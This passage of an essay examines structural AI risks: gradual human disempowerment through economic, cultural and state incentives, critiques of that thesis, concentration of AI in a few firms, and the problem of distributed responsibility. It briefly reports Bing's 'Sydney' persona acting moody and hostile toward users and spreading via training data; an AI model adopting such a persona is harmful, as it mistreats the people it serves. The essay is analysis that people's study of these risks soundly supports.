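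Ideas and customs have always depended on people to spread them. One that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, which roughly limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, an idea could spread because it is easy for AI to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, and companies now train their products to avoid it, so the example is weak evidence that culture will escape human control.

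**The state.** Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and are often less responsive to their citizens. To see why, suppose a government cares only about its own power and values silencing its critics as much as 3 units of tax revenue, but doing so would reduce people's earnings by a tenth. If taxes on earnings bring in 60 units, the government would lose 6, more than silencing critics is worth to it. If AI companies pay most of the tax and taxes on earnings bring in only 10, it would lose just 1 and come out ahead. Automated police and soldiers would also be less likely than people to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

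Norway remained a democracy after it found large amounts of oil in 1969, so a change in a state's incentives does not by itself determine whether democracy survives. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions, and it still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. No state has yet been in a position where it needs people for almost nothing, so the effect of that change is unknown.

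Kulveit and colleagues fear that if one of these institutions tried to correct another, it could simply move the problem. If people lose their wages, for example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Ellul also described remedies that create new problems, but Kulveit and colleagues identify who gains at each step, which makes their argument easier to check. They also propose measurements, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

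### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Jedlička accused Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism. He objects that their account includes feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that would slow or reverse the process, and that it treats people as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, since many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise.

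He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, for example, while China's ruling party tightly controls companies and public debate. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to an expected AI breakthrough strongly enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the breakthrough arrives. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their response might therefore help prevent it.

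The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues treat AI as the main cause of the changes they describe, but they explain those changes by what managers, voters and ministers have reason to do, and they propose ways to intervene. They therefore do not assume that technology follows a logic of its own.

They also have a good answer to the historical examples. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not yet make their programmes without them. A strike by workers an employer no longer needs costs it nothing. The Luddites fared worse. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the machines spread. These examples show that people resist, but they give less reason to expect them to win, especially if they wait until their work has lost its value.

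Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could last a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also suggests that people whose living depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. All this is compatible with the process Kulveit and colleagues fear. His objection to their claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent" is stronger. Competition gives every country a reason to adopt AI, but not a reason to give up the same protections, and one large society whose people kept their influence would make the claim false.

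### Control by a few companies

Power could also pass from most people to a few. Pope Leo claims in *Magnifica Humanitas* (paras. 5 and 95) that a few private firms control AI. He also warns there that such concentrated power "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight" (quoted in Religion News Service, *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI*). He does not think regulation is enough and wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from a mentality of armed competition that he sees in business as well as in war.

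The claim is accurate for the most capable models, which few organisations can afford to train, but less accurate for AI in general, since anyone with suitable computers can run models whose weights are public. Concentration can reduce risk, because a government can more easily inspect five companies than five hundred, and five companies can more easily agree to slow down together. It can also increase risk, because each of the five will have more money for lobbying and more control over what outsiders learn.

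At the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He listed the need to make money, stay at the front of research and satisfy geopolitical demands, as well as pride and ambition. He believed many people in the laboratories sincerely mean well, but said these incentives would always influence them.

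Olah is well placed to know, and his remark fits the structural view that replacing bad people with good ones would not remove the pressure. But his admission was general and did Anthropic little harm, since he did not name any decision that the company had got wrong. His main remedy was outside critics whom the incentives cannot sway, but critics cannot make a company correct the failures they point out.

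### Does blaming institutions excuse everyone?

People write an institution's rules and give its orders. If we say that incentives caused a death, we may seem to excuse both the engineer who switched off the brake and the executive who rewarded quick results. Bunge, who rejected engineers' claims to be mere instruments, would have been suspicious of that explanation.

Philosophers and political theorists call this difficulty the problem of many hands, a name the American political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Blaming only the person at the top overlooks what everyone else did, and blaming everyone equally ignores the difference between a minister's part in the decision and a typist's. Thompson proposed judging each official by what they did, knew and could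 have prevented. In a later paper he added that some people should have the specific job of finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works.

Institutions can still produce results that we cannot trace to any one member's judgement. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a voting problem of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three managers must decide whether to run a dangerous test, which they should run only if both the isolation and the monitoring are adequate.

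| | Is the isolation adequate? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Should we run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Manager B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each safeguard separately, both pass and the test goes ahead, though two of the three managers think it is unsafe. The test would not go ahead if they voted on it directly. All three may have judged honestly and carefully, so any explanation of the decision has to include the procedure. This does not excuse anyone, since people adopted the procedure and B and C could have objected when they saw the result.

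Putting more blame on the company does not make the engineer less to blame. If ten people sign an order they know will kill someone, each can be fully responsible for signing it.

The Uber case suggests that looking only for a guilty individual can excuse more people than blaming the institution does. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone shortly before the crash, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one and had left the driver as almost the only safeguard. The people who made those decisions did not face criminal charges.

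Even when nobody deserves blame for a harm, as with the fishing households on the lake, someone may have a duty to prevent it from happening again. Regulators could introduce trading halts after the Flash Crash without first deciding who was guilty. People who can change the rules and know what the present ones lead to become more blameworthy the longer they leave them alone. The leaders of AI companies can no longer say that nobody told them about their incentives, since one of them described them at the Vatican.
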